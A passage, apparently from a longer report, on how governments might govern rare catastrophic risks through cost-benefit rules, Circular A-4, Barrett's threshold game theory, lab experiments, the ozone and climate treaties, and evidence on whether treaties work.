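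The cost-benefit case is weaker for smaller countries. A country with a fifth of America's population that valued each life at a fifth of the American figure would count only a twenty-fifth of the benefit, or about $26 billion on the cautious assumptions, so it would not fund a $400 billion package alone. Shulman and Thornley reply that countries could share the cost, and that a coalition could afford measures too expensive even for the United States. But sharing the cost requires an agreement, and each country would still be tempted to let others pay.

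The argument about pandemics is better supported because it can draw on experience. One estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad has about a 1% chance of happening each year, reducing the chance to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures in the package would cost slightly less than that.

Congress has spent far less than this. The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019 and, according to Shulman and Thornley, not much more in the years after Covid-19. Legislators included $2.7 billion for pandemic prevention in a large spending bill but, despite the pandemic and a favourable cost-benefit analysis, dropped it before the bill became the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022.

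Shulman and Thornley concede that politicians have little incentive to promote such measures and that the public is unlikely to demand them. They propose that people who care about the issue draw attention to it and build public support. Their calculation gives officials a good reason to act, but they don't expect it to be enough without some public concern.

### Catastrophic risk in American guidance

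American agencies have to estimate the costs and benefits of major regulations before issuing them. The Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's executive office, explains how in Circular A-4. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) proposed adding instructions on catastrophic risk to the 2003 version, which was still in use. At the time, no agency had published a cost-benefit assessment of regulation to prevent bioterrorism or control dangerous AI.

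The proposal also included an executive order that would require agencies to report every year on the catastrophic risks in their fields. Agencies use Circular A-4 to assess a rule only after they have decided to write one. An annual report might make them consider a hazard that they would otherwise ignore.

Some economists object that nobody can assign a meaningful probability to an unprecedented catastrophe. John Kay and Mervyn King think people can discuss such events only through stories. Others would rely on the precautionary principle, which in its strong forms requires governments to act against extreme threats even when they can't estimate the probability. Phillips-Robins answers that people reveal a rough probability by what they do. For example, someone who takes the subway every day must think an attack on it is very unlikely, even if they refuse to give a number. The proposal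 would still require a written justification alongside the figures, because multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can produce almost any answer.

The Biden administration published a draft revision of Circular A-4 in April 2023. According to Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023), in *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, a footnote in the draft encouraged analysts to consider whether a rule involving catastrophic risk could impose costs on future generations. They wanted the guidance to also state that even very unlikely catastrophes count as important. They also wanted full review of any rule that might affect such a risk, even if the rule's economic effects were small.

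The draft also suggested a way to proceed without a probability estimate. *U.S. Regulatory Updates to Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2023) warns that reviewers might reject estimates of man-made catastrophic risks as too speculative, and recommends the draft's "break-even analysis" instead. Suppose a laboratory rule costs $2 billion a year and helps prevent a pandemic that would cost $10 trillion. The rule pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of the pandemic by at least 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000. Officials then only have to judge whether the reduction is likely to be at least that large.

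Hardly anyone outside a small circle took part in the revision of Circular A-4. Xie, Hay and Hirsch (2023) found in *Care to Comment* that fewer than 200 of the nearly 4,500 comments the government received were unique. Not all specialists agreed with the result. In *Circular A-4 peer review comments and guidance for future revisions*, the economist Viscusi objects that the government made only minor changes in response to an extensive peer review.

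The final version, published in November 2023, lowered the default discount rate from 3% to 2%, set still lower rates for the distant future, and dropped the alternative rate of 7%, according to the National Law Review. Lower rates give more weight to distant losses. A loss of $1 billion a hundred years from now counts as about $1 million today at 7%, $52 million at 3% and $138 million at a constant 2%.

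The new guidance did not last long. It was due to apply to all proposed rules and certain final rules from March 2024, and to other final rules from January 2025, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023). That same month, President Trump signed an executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), which told the budget director to revoke the guidance and bring back the 2003 version. In April the director, Vought, also revoked the matching guidance for federal spending programmes and restored a version from 1992 (*Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, 2025). Trump also cancelled the Biden order behind the revision, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*.

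The older guidance does not stop an agency from counting catastrophic risks. Shulman and Thornley's cautious calculation passes a cost-benefit test even at the old 7% discount rate. But other changes have made new regulation harder, regardless of its benefits. The same January order requires agencies to eliminate ten existing regulations for each new one (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*, 2026). In February 2026, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its 2024 guidance on valuing lives, partly because the guidance could appear to inflate benefits to justify regulation.

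Better guidance alone might have changed little. *Guidance Is Not Enough*, an article on the revision and its reversal, treats the obstacles to implementing good practice as a major concern in themselves.

### Consent and durability

Even if experts and officials can make rules without public attention, it isn't obvious that they should. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that a small, unrepresentative group has too much influence over how governments think about catastrophe. Many of its members work at a few elite universities or in the San Francisco Bay Area, and very rich donors provide much of its funding. Its most influential writers also count a failure to reach advanced technology as an existential catastrophe, which most people probably would not.

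The group already has access to governments. Cremer and Kemp note that a report by the UN Secretary-General referred to existential risks and that Boris Johnson cited Ord while he was British prime minister. The two want a wider range of people to decide which risks are worth taking, partly through organised public deliberation.

Shulman and Thornley address part of this objection by asking governments to spend only what citizens are willing to pay, including whatever they would give for the sake of future generations. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley reject giving enormous weight to people who might exist in the far future, because this could justify cutting pensions and medical care for a tiny reduction in extinction risk, which voters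 would not accept.

This approach limits the influence of the specialists' values but still relies on their probability estimates. The estimated benefits depend on Ord's figures, and a citizen who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a million has not agreed to pay to reduce a risk of one in ten. Using people's wages to infer what they would pay is also different from asking them.

Voters can't examine every regulation, and they elect representatives partly so that they don't have to. In a survey by Gilens and colleagues, a large majority of Americans preferred preventing disasters to paying for relief. Most voters would probably approve of a government quietly funding vaccine research. A government has a weaker claim to their consent if it quietly bans a technology or closes an industry, because many people would object if they knew. Publishing the reasons and holding a vote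 in the legislature would strengthen that claim in either case, though both make opponents more likely to notice.

A rule that few people know about has few defenders if opponents eventually notice it. The revised Circular A-4 was especially easy to remove because one president had issued it and the next could cancel it alone. Only Congress can repeal the 2022 law on global catastrophic risks, but opponents have little reason to seek repeal because the law mainly requires assessments and planning.

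A treaty doesn't necessarily offer more protection. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted thirty years, through several changes of president and the end of the Soviet Union. In 2002 President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from it without a vote in Congress and met little public opposition.

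## The view that costs and incentives decide, whatever the public thinks

President Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty after his administration concluded that the United States would be safer without it. Many economists think such calculations decide the fate of every treaty. On this view, a government joins if it expects to do better inside than outside, and it leaves or cheats if it doesn't. Public fear therefore can't hold a treaty together when every member gains by free riding, nor is it needed when every member gains by keeping the treaty.

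The economist Scott Barrett applies this reasoning to catastrophes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2012). Economists had usually assumed that environmental damage grows smoothly as effort falls, and their models predict that countries will free ride and treaties will achieve little. Barrett examines what changes if there is a threshold, a level of joint effort below which the catastrophe happens and above which countries avoid it.

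### When governments know the threshold

Suppose ten countries can each pay 10 towards preventing a catastrophe, and prevention takes the full 100. If they pay less, the catastrophe strikes with probability p and costs each of them 100. When the other nine pay, a country that withdraws saves 10 but takes on an expected loss of 100p, so it does better to pay if p is above 10%. If p is 50%, withdrawing saves it 10 but adds an expected loss of 50.

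The countries could still fail to pay, because a government that expects the other nine to pay nothing would waste its own 10 by contributing. Either everyone pays or nobody does, and both outcomes are stable, although all ten countries prefer the one in which everyone pays. Game theorists call this a coordination game. A treaty can solve it without penalties by assuring each government that the others will pay.

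Barrett shows that a treaty's members can make withdrawal unattractive by how they respond to it. Suppose six countries have 40 each and must pay a total of 120 to avert a catastrophe. If they fall short, each loses, on average, 90% of whatever it has left. The treaty asks each country for 20. If one leaves, the other five do best to cut their combined payment from 100 to 84. The country that left can then pay the missing 36 or risk the catastrophe, and either way it expects to end up with 4, compared with 20 if it had stayed. This works only if the five can commit to their payment first and the sixth believes them.

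### When governments don't know the threshold

Now suppose scientists know only that the threshold lies between 50 and 150, with every value equally likely. If all ten countries pay, the total is 100 and the chance of falling short is 50%. If one withdraws, the total drops to 90 and the chance rises to 60%. Withdrawing raises that country's expected loss by 10p but saves it 10, so it gains by not paying whenever p is below 1. The other nine countries bear the same extra risk, so the group's expected loss rises by 100p.

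At a p of 50%, a country that withdraws saves 10 and adds 5 to its own expected loss, while the group's expected loss rises by 50. The next country faces the same choice and also withdraws. After five have left, the remaining payments no longer reduce the risk, so the other five stop paying too. Each country ends up with an expected loss of 50. If all had paid, each would have borne only 35, a payment of 10 plus an expected loss of 25.

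This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each country does best by not paying, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all paid. A treaty for a prisoners' dilemma needs some way to punish countries that leave or cheat, and governments find such punishments much harder to agree on.

Better science could turn the dilemma back into a coordination game. If the range narrows to between 75 and 125, a withdrawal adds 20 points to the chance of falling short. At a p of 50%, the country then loses 10 by withdrawing, the same amount it saves. If the range is any narrower, the country does better to stay in.

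In one of Barrett's own examples, twenty countries know that they need 600 units of effort. They can coordinate if the catastrophe would cost each of them about 421 or more. If they know only that the threshold lies between 590 and 610, each country's loss has to be at least 8,703 before coordination can rule the catastrophe out. Yet the loss at which prevention is worth its cost to the group hardly changes, rising from 50 to 55. (The group's figure is lower even with a known threshold because the effort also slows ordinary warming, and each country counts only its own share of that benefit.)

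Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be has no such effect in Barrett's model. A country with equal chances of losing 50 or 150 behaves as if it knew it would lose 100, because the model assumes that governments act on the average loss. Barrett jokes that the world could solve the problem with a Doomsday Machine, set to cause a catastrophe at a specified concentration of greenhouse gases.

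The theory suggests that some rare catastrophic risks are much easier to govern than others. Astronomers can calculate roughly how hard a spacecraft must push an asteroid to make it miss, so governments would know how much effort they needed. There is probably no such threshold for preventing laboratory accidents. Each careless laboratory adds a little to the world's risk, and a country that tightens its rules bears the whole cost for a small share of the benefit.

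### Rarity, and whose estimate counts

In the example with ten countries, p is the chance that the catastrophe strikes if they do too little, and it is low for a rare hazard. If p is 5%, each country's expected loss is 5, so none will pay 10 even if all of them know the threshold. They would be right not to, since together they would spend 100 to avoid an expected loss of 50.

But a rare catastrophe might cost far more than 100. If the loss is 100,000, a 1% chance gives an expected loss of 1,000. Even if the threshold could be anywhere between 50 and 150, withdrawing would cost a country 100 and save it only 10, so every country would pay. Low probability alone therefore doesn't make agreement impossible.

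The economist Martin Weitzman considered an extreme case of this reasoning, in which the possible losses grow so fast as their probability shrinks that the expected benefit of prevention is infinite. Barrett notes that each country should then act whatever the others do. That conclusion depends on people putting an infinite value on survival, but they don't, since they accept a small risk of death when they cross a road.

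Governments may also count much less than the full loss. A minister who is numb to large numbers and expects to leave office in four years might treat a loss of 100,000 as if it were 5,000. The expected loss is then 50 and withdrawing costs 5, so the country stops paying.

A treaty depends on the estimate of p held by whoever decides on the payment, usually a cabinet, a finance ministry or the legislature that has to ratify. It can go ahead if these people put p at 50%, even when the public puts it at 1%, but it may not if the finance ministry thinks the danger is imaginary, however frightened the public is. An epistemic community could help by giving all ten governments the same estimate.

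If the effort fails unless every country pays, the most sceptical government can stop it. Suppose nine governments put the probability of catastrophe at 50% and the tenth puts it at 5%. The tenth won't pay 10 to avoid an expected loss of 5. The other nine would gain by paying it slightly more than 5 in total to join, because each of them expects to lose 50 otherwise.

Public concern can also change the calculation directly, because losing votes is a cost too. With the threshold anywhere between 50 and 150 and a p of 50%, a withdrawal saves 10 and costs 5. If angry voters added the equivalent of another 6 to the cost of withdrawing, the government would stay. Taken strictly, the incentive view treats public opinion as one cost among several, though its supporters usually think it is small compared with what industry and the treasury stand to lose.

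### Experiments with students

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested this kind of problem by putting students into groups of six and giving each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account, without talking to the others. If the account reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If it didn't, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it, depending on the group.

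Hurlstone, Wang and colleagues (2016) report in *Cooperation studies of catastrophe avoidance* that half the groups reached the €120 target when the risk was 90%, one in ten did at 50%, and none did at 10%. They conclude that countries will cooperate only if they perceive the risk as high. But the players facing lower risks had little reason to pay. A player who gave a fair share of €20 kept €20 if the group succeeded. If nobody gave anything, each player would keep on average €4 at a 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Giving nothing was therefore the sensible choice at 10%, and at 50% it made no difference on average.

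The failures at 90% risk are harder to explain. Barrett attributes them to the ban on communication, and a later experiment by Tavoni and colleagues (2011) supports this. It set the risk at 50% and let some players announce non-binding pledges. With pledges, the share of groups that succeeded rose from 50% to 70% when players started out equal, and from 20% to 60% when the experimenters had made half of them poorer.

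Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg then compared uncertainty about the loss with uncertainty about the threshold in an experiment published in 2012. Groups of ten had to buy enough chips between them to avoid losing €15 each. Every player could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each, and each chip returned 5 cents to every member of the group. Players could propose a target and make pledges before they bought.

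When the players knew they needed 150 chips, 80% of groups avoided the loss. When they knew the threshold but the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, every group did. When they knew the loss but the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, only 10% of groups avoided the loss.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg then asked how narrow the range has to be. The players had to buy some of the €1 chips to reach 150, so the outcome should depend on how much a chip was worth to its buyer. If the threshold lies between 100 and 200, each additional chip within that range lowers the chance of losing €15 by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer. The chip also returns 5 cents, so it is worth only 20 cents in total to a buyer who pays €1 for it. Players are therefore tempted not to buy these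 chips, even though each one is worth ten times as much, or €2, to the group.

| Chips needed | Value of a €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 for the last chip needed | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

Groups succeeded only where a €1 chip was worth more than €1 to the person buying it. Even then, fewer than half of the groups succeeded when the range was 145 to 155.

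Real governments might get better information while they are still negotiating. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested the effect of such information on 240 people from an Australian university, who played a version of Milinski's game with dollars in groups of six. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range to $84–156 or to $108–132.

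The researchers compared the groups by the share that gave at least $120, the average threshold in every version. It was 90% among groups that knew the threshold, 30% among those that never received a warning, 40% after the wide warning and 70% after the narrow one. With only ten groups of each kind, the difference between 30% and 70% could be chance. Only two of the ten groups with the narrow warning gave the $132, or $22 a player, that guaranteed safety.

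This experiment also shows a weakness in the theory. Purely self-interested players who didn't know the threshold would have given about $11 per group. The real players gave $101, close to the $107 that would have been best for the group as a whole. They still had only about a 42% chance of avoiding the catastrophe, because guaranteeing their safety would have cost all $240 they had. Uncertainty about the threshold made safety too expensive in this game, and free riding did little additional harm. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, full cooperation would have removed the risk, so their results are better evidence of free riding.

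### From students to states

These experiments test whether people respond to incentives as the theory predicts, but they can't show that governments face the same incentives. The experimenters told players how likely the catastrophe was, how much they would lose and what range the threshold lay in. Governments argue about all of these, and sometimes about whether the hazard exists. The gains from free riding also differ, since a student gains a few euros while a minister may please an industry that employs thousands of people.

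Unlike the students, states can also restrict trade, offer aid, delay and renegotiate. But they are far more unequal than players with identical endowments. When Burton-Chellew and colleagues gave some players more money and put the poorer ones at greater risk, only 13% of groups succeeded, compared with 88% when everyone had the same wealth and risk. A hazard that mainly threatens poor countries may therefore be especially hard to govern.

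The experiments show the direction of the effect more convincingly than its size. Although 80% of student groups coordinated on a known threshold, treaties might not succeed at the same rate. But uncertainty about the threshold has reduced success in several experiments with different rules, as the theory predicts, and it would be surprising if it didn't affect governments too.

### Ozone

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying it. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, which committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. The Montreal Protocol, adopted in September 1987, required wealthy countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998.

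Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the United States pushed for the Montreal Protocol because the benefits to the country far exceeded the costs. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated benefits to the United States of $3,575 billion and costs of $21 billion, in 1985 dollars. Even if no other country had joined, following the same rules would have brought Americans $1,373 billion in benefits at the same cost. The agency expected over five million skin cancer deaths by 2165 without controls.

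These estimates gave heavy weight to Americans who had not yet been born, but even 1% of the estimated benefits would have exceeded the costs. The estimates also influenced the decision. The Reagan administration's budget office was sceptical of strict controls, while its environmental agency favoured them. According to a senior participant whom Sunstein quotes, a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers provided "a major break" by finding that the benefits far outweighed the costs.

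On these figures, the United States was not in a prisoners' dilemma. It still needed other countries to act, because American action alone would have reduced ozone loss by 2100 only from 50% to 49%, while the protocol would have limited it to 1.2%.

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had fought regulation in the 1970s, and one of its executives told a Senate panel that the link to ozone was "purely speculative". But in 1986 it supported an international freeze. Sunstein says the likely reasons were that the company had made progress on substitutes, CFCs were not especially profitable, and opposing controls was bad for its reputation. DuPont also warned that an agreement had to be broad, or production would move to countries that stayed outside it.

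The Montreal Protocol discouraged countries from staying out by restricting trade in CFCs between members and non-members. Suppose a country saves $100 million a year by staying out, but loses $5 million of profitable trade with each country that joins. It will stay out if there are ten members, because it loses only $50 million, but join if there are forty, because it would otherwise lose $200 million. Barrett argues that the trade restrictions in this way turned a prisoners' dilemma into a coordination game. The protocol also required ratification by at least eleven countries, with two thirds of the world's consumption, before it could take effect, to make sure enough countries were members from the start.

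Poorer countries had less to gain. They used few CFCs but expected to need more, and India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for over 90% of CFCs. The protocol let developing countries increase their use for ten years before they had to cut it. A fund, which Sunstein says began with $400 million, helped them pay to replace CFCs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after governments had agreed to set up the fund.

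Governments also made the limits easy to tighten. If members can't reach consensus on stricter limits for chemicals the protocol already covers, they can adopt them by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The decision binds every member without further ratification, so no single legislature can block it. Adding new chemicals requires an amendment, which each state has to ratify. In 1990, as the science grew stronger and substitutes improved, members agreed to eliminate the main CFCs by 2000. By the time of Sunstein's article, global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95%.

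The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, which many companies had adopted in place of CFCs. These gases don't damage the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. Few voters had heard of them. American manufacturers supported the amendment because they expected to sell the replacements, and in 2022 the US Senate approved it by 69 votes to 27. From 2033, members of the amendment may not trade hydrofluorocarbons with countries that have not joined it. Kigali is probably the best evidence in this section for the incentive view, because the same Senate would almost certainly have rejected a general treaty to limit greenhouse gases.

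### Climate

The United States had much less to gain from the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set limits on greenhouse gases for industrial countries. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, whose figures Sunstein uses, estimated that it would most likely cost the United States $325 billion. The cost could have been as low as $91 billion if all countries could trade emission permits, or as high as $852 billion without effective trading. Sunstein reports that prominent analyses found the American benefits far smaller than the costs. Climate change might cost the world $4 trillion by one influential estimate, but Kyoto would have prevented little of that damage because developing countries, whose emissions were growing fastest, had no limits.

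Five months before the Kyoto climate conference, the U.S. Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never submitted it for ratification, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. As Barrett explained soon after the conference, the protocol could take effect only after 55 countries with 55% of the industrial countries' carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. It took effect in 2005 without the United States.

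Several governments that looked more generous had accepted targets they had nearly met or already passed. Russia promised not to exceed its 1990 emissions level, but its emissions had already fallen 30% below that level as its economy shrank. Germany's target was an 8% cut, and its emissions were already 10% below the 1990 level, largely because of the economic collapse in the former East Germany. Kyoto had no trade restrictions to keep countries in, and Canada, which was well over its target, announced in 2011 that it would withdraw. All the countries that stayed in with binding targets complied for the first period, from 2008 to 2012, but about nine of them emitted more than their limits at home and bought permits and credits to cover the excess.

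Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target and the others review it. The pledges made before the conference would have limited warming to about 2.7°C, but the agreed goal was well below 2°C. Barrett and Dannenberg tested a similar system of pledges and reviews on students. The groups set targets too low to be safe, pledged less than their targets and paid less than their pledges. Letting players rate one another's pledges or payments helped only slightly.

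The temperature limit in the Paris Agreement is not the known threshold that Barrett's theory requires, because scientists don't know where the dangerous changes begin, and governments are aware of this. The United States left the agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. The political scientist Jessica Green argued in an article that a fixation on emissions would not remove carbon from the world's economy, according to the University of Toronto School of the Environment's *Global Climate Policy Is Broken* (2025).

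Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, objects that Sunstein's comparison underestimates how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion. A government could phase out CFCs by dealing with a modest number of companies and products, whereas greenhouse gases come from power stations, cars, farms, steelworks and much else. This is a fair criticism of treating the two treaties as a controlled experiment, but it mostly explains why the costs differed, so it doesn't refute the claim that costs decided the outcome.

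### Did public alarm do the work?

The action on ozone can also be credited to public alarm. After newspapers reported Rowland and Molina's theory, Americans cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half before any law required it. Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency new powers in 1977, and the agency banned CFCs in most sprays the following year. In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957. The "hole" became famous and, according to one account that Sunstein cites, transformed the negotiations.

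Public alarm may also have created the low costs that the incentive view relies on. American companies began looking for substitutes because they faced worried customers and regulation at home. When serious negotiations started in 1986, they had less to lose from a treaty than their European competitors. If the public had ignored the theory in 1974, the estimate of $21 billion might have been much higher.

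The timing only partly supports this argument. The United States began pressing for international controls in 1983, two years before anyone reported the ozone hole, and it asked other countries to copy a ban it already had. Yet American alarm in the 1970s produced no treaty. European governments refused for a decade, and Britain, home to the CFC producer Imperial Chemical Industries, was among the most resistant. Most European publics were indifferent. Britain changed its position after the company saw that it could make money from substitutes, although the scientific evidence had also grown stronger.

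Sunstein gives public concern some credit for the Montreal Protocol, since skin cancer was easy to imagine, and also notes that giving up spray cans was little hardship. People have been alarmed about climate change too, but cutting emissions means changing how they heat their homes and travel. Public alarm probably started the American search for substitutes and helped make the treaty urgent. It doesn't explain as well why countries with indifferent publics joined, or why they kept to the rules after the news stopped covering the ozone hole.

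### What a treaty can't do for later generations

In Barrett's analysis, the countries that prevent the catastrophe gain from doing so. But with many rare catastrophic risks, most of the people who would gain from prevention have not been born. *International Climate Agreements and the Scream of Greta* (Maggi and Staiger, 2022) models what a treaty can achieve when future generations can't take part in the negotiations. Maggi and Staiger assume that every country joins and keeps its promises, so free riding on a treaty does not cause the failures they find.

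In their model, each generation chooses how much to consume, and consumption causes emissions that build up over time. Without a treaty, countries carry on as usual until the world reaches the brink of catastrophe. The generation alive at that point cuts its emissions sharply, because it would suffer the catastrophe itself. It survives, but it and every later generation must consume much less.

A treaty makes each country take account of the harm it does to others alive at the time, so emissions grow more slowly and the world reaches the brink later, or perhaps never. But emissions are still higher than they would be if the negotiators gave weight to future people. In some cases, a planner who gave future people weight would keep the world from ever reaching the brink, while the best treaty that living people would sign only delays it. Once the world is at the brink, a treaty can do little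 except help countries coordinate.

Suppose a precaution would cost each of ten countries 10 units. If all ten adopt it, each country's expected losses fall by 6 for people now alive and by 30 for later generations. If living people count only their own losses, even a perfectly enforced treaty would fail, because every government would be paying 10 for a benefit of 6. If they counted their descendants' losses at a fifth of their own, the benefit would rise to 12 and all ten would sign.

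A 2013 experiment by Jacquet and colleagues suggests people may give later generations even less weight. They ran Milinski's game with a 90% risk, but changed when the reward for success arrived and who received it. 70% of groups succeeded when players got the money the next day, and 36% did when players had to wait seven weeks. No group succeeded when the money went to planting trees that would mostly benefit future generations.

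In Maggi and Staiger's model, outcomes are worse when countries reach the brink of collapse at different times. The most vulnerable countries may then collapse one after another, because the others consider only the cost of taking in refugees. A treaty can save some of them by letting threatened countries pay others to emit less, but a small or poor country may not be able to pay enough.

Concern for descendants doesn't remove every problem either. When Maggi and Staiger add it to their model, a country may emit more now because it expects all countries to share the cost of a later rescue. Their last-minute rescue also depends on people seeing the brink in time to stop, and an engineered germ might not give them that warning.

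## The view that a treaty is the wrong first aim

Even a treaty that suits every current government can take years to negotiate and ratify, and it may then change very little. Some scholars and officials therefore think governments should start with smaller measures, which don't require dozens of legislatures to vote on a subject that few voters follow. A few regulators can agree on common standards, exporters can refuse to sell dangerous equipment, a jurisdiction with a large market can set rules for whatever its residents buy, and courts and insurers can make companies pay for the risks they create.

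Several of the policy specialists whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed leaned towards this view and were most hopeful about arrangements outside government, such as codes of conduct, technical standards and the influence of research funders. A UN specialist in health security doubted that international agreements would settle who gets scarce supplies in an emergency, because British and American leaders would have to put their own citizens first.

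### The measured effects of treaties

More than 250,000 international treaties exist. In 2022, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first analysis to combine the research on whether treaties work, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties among more than two countries. Only 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

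Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, that treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. Some made things worse. Countries that joined the UN's children's rights convention, for example, tended to have more child labour afterwards, possibly because repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

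Outside trade and finance, the researchers found that treaties tended to have better results when members could enforce them by imposing financial sanctions on a country or expelling it. They found no such link for complaint, oversight or transparency procedures. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also seemed more effective, and Poirier suggests in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that a handful of countries may be more like-minded and feel more accountable to one another.

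More surprisingly, the effects were largest when researchers measured them from a treaty's signing, much smaller from ratification, and absent from entry into force, as Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Poirier attributes this to negotiations, which bring officials together, involve campaigners and attract news coverage. If that is right, a treaty that hardly anyone notices may be less effective, which is a problem for people who hope to govern catastrophic risks quietly.

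These findings justify suspicion of treaties without enforcement, but they don't show that a treaty on a catastrophic risk would fail. Governments that accept enforcement may already be more serious about the problem, so adding sanctions to a weak treaty might not help as much as the comparison implies. Success is also easier to see in trade, where a treaty changes the customs figures every year, than in preventing nuclear war, where success means that no war happens.

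### When compliance is easy

Governments keep most of their treaty promises. In the early 1990s a group of scholars, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, concluded that treaties don't need much enforcement. They argued that when states break the rules, it is usually because the wording is vague, the government lacks money or staff, or circumstances have changed, so help and discussion work better than punishment.

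In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom reply with a story about school orchestras. A school board member hears that her district has cut rehearsals by 75%. She attends concerts there and in a district that made no cuts, counts similarly few mistakes in both, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose what to commit to, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

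The most important feature of a treaty is therefore its depth, or how much it changes what states do. Downs and colleagues model a prisoners' dilemma in which two countries each charge 100% tariffs on the other's goods and could agree to cut them. The only penalty for cheating is that the other country stops cooperating for a while. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% survives if cheating brings two rounds of punishment. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the punishment has to last longer. Even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

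If the model is roughly right, countries that can't punish one another will sign shallow treaties and then comply with them. American and Soviet arms control mostly followed this pattern until the late 1980s. The interim agreement of 1972 froze land-based missile launchers at the number each side already had or was building. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%. Later treaties required real cuts, but the Soviet Union was changing so fast that it is hard to say what would have happened without the treaties.

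The link between deep commitments and strong enforcement is clearer in trade. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much deeper commitments in 1994, they also agreed that rulings would take effect unless every member objected. This enforcement also weakened, because by December 2019 the United States had blocked so many appointments to the appeals body that the body could no longer hear cases. A losing country could then avoid a final ruling by appealing.

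Downs and colleagues also call the Montreal Protocol shallow. They cite two 1994 analyses, one of them by Barrett, which suggested that countries would have cut CFCs by nearly as much without the protocol. Their conclusion fits the American cost estimates better than the later payments to poorer countries and repeated tightening of limits. Barrett himself later gave the protocol's trade restrictions much more credit.

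### Treaties that grow

Defenders of treaties reply that a shallow treaty can be a first step. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, describes how scholars returned to this idea after decades in which many international relations specialists had treated law as secondary to power. A treaty can create a permanent staff and regular meetings, and it gives officials who want stricter rules something to cite at home.

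The World Health Organization's tobacco convention, adopted in 2003, is one of the better examples. According to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, negotiating and ratifying it legitimised norms that countries then found easier to put into practice. Members added a protocol on smuggled tobacco in 2012. When Philip Morris challenged Uruguay's cigarette packaging rules, Uruguay relied on the convention in its successful defence.

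But the smuggling protocol took effect only in 2018, fifteen years after governments adopted the convention. That delay is tolerable for smoking, which kills people steadily and gives governments time to improve the rules, but it may be too long for a technology that changes every few months. The Hoffman study only partly supports this defence, because it found signs that treaties work through norms but no sign that their effects build up after they become law.

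Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner point out in *Limits of International Law Fifteen Years Later* that courts and police enforce domestic law, but states mostly have to enforce international law on one another. If states have no incentive to do so, a new secretariat won't give them one.

### A club of regulators

In June 1974 West German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a bank in Cologne that had lost heavily on currency trades. Other banks had already paid it German marks that day but did not receive the dollars due to them in New York. By the end of the year the central bank governors of the Group of Ten rich countries had created a committee of bank supervisors in Basel, Switzerland. The committee now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions, according to *History of the Basel Committee*, published by its host, the Bank for International Settlements.

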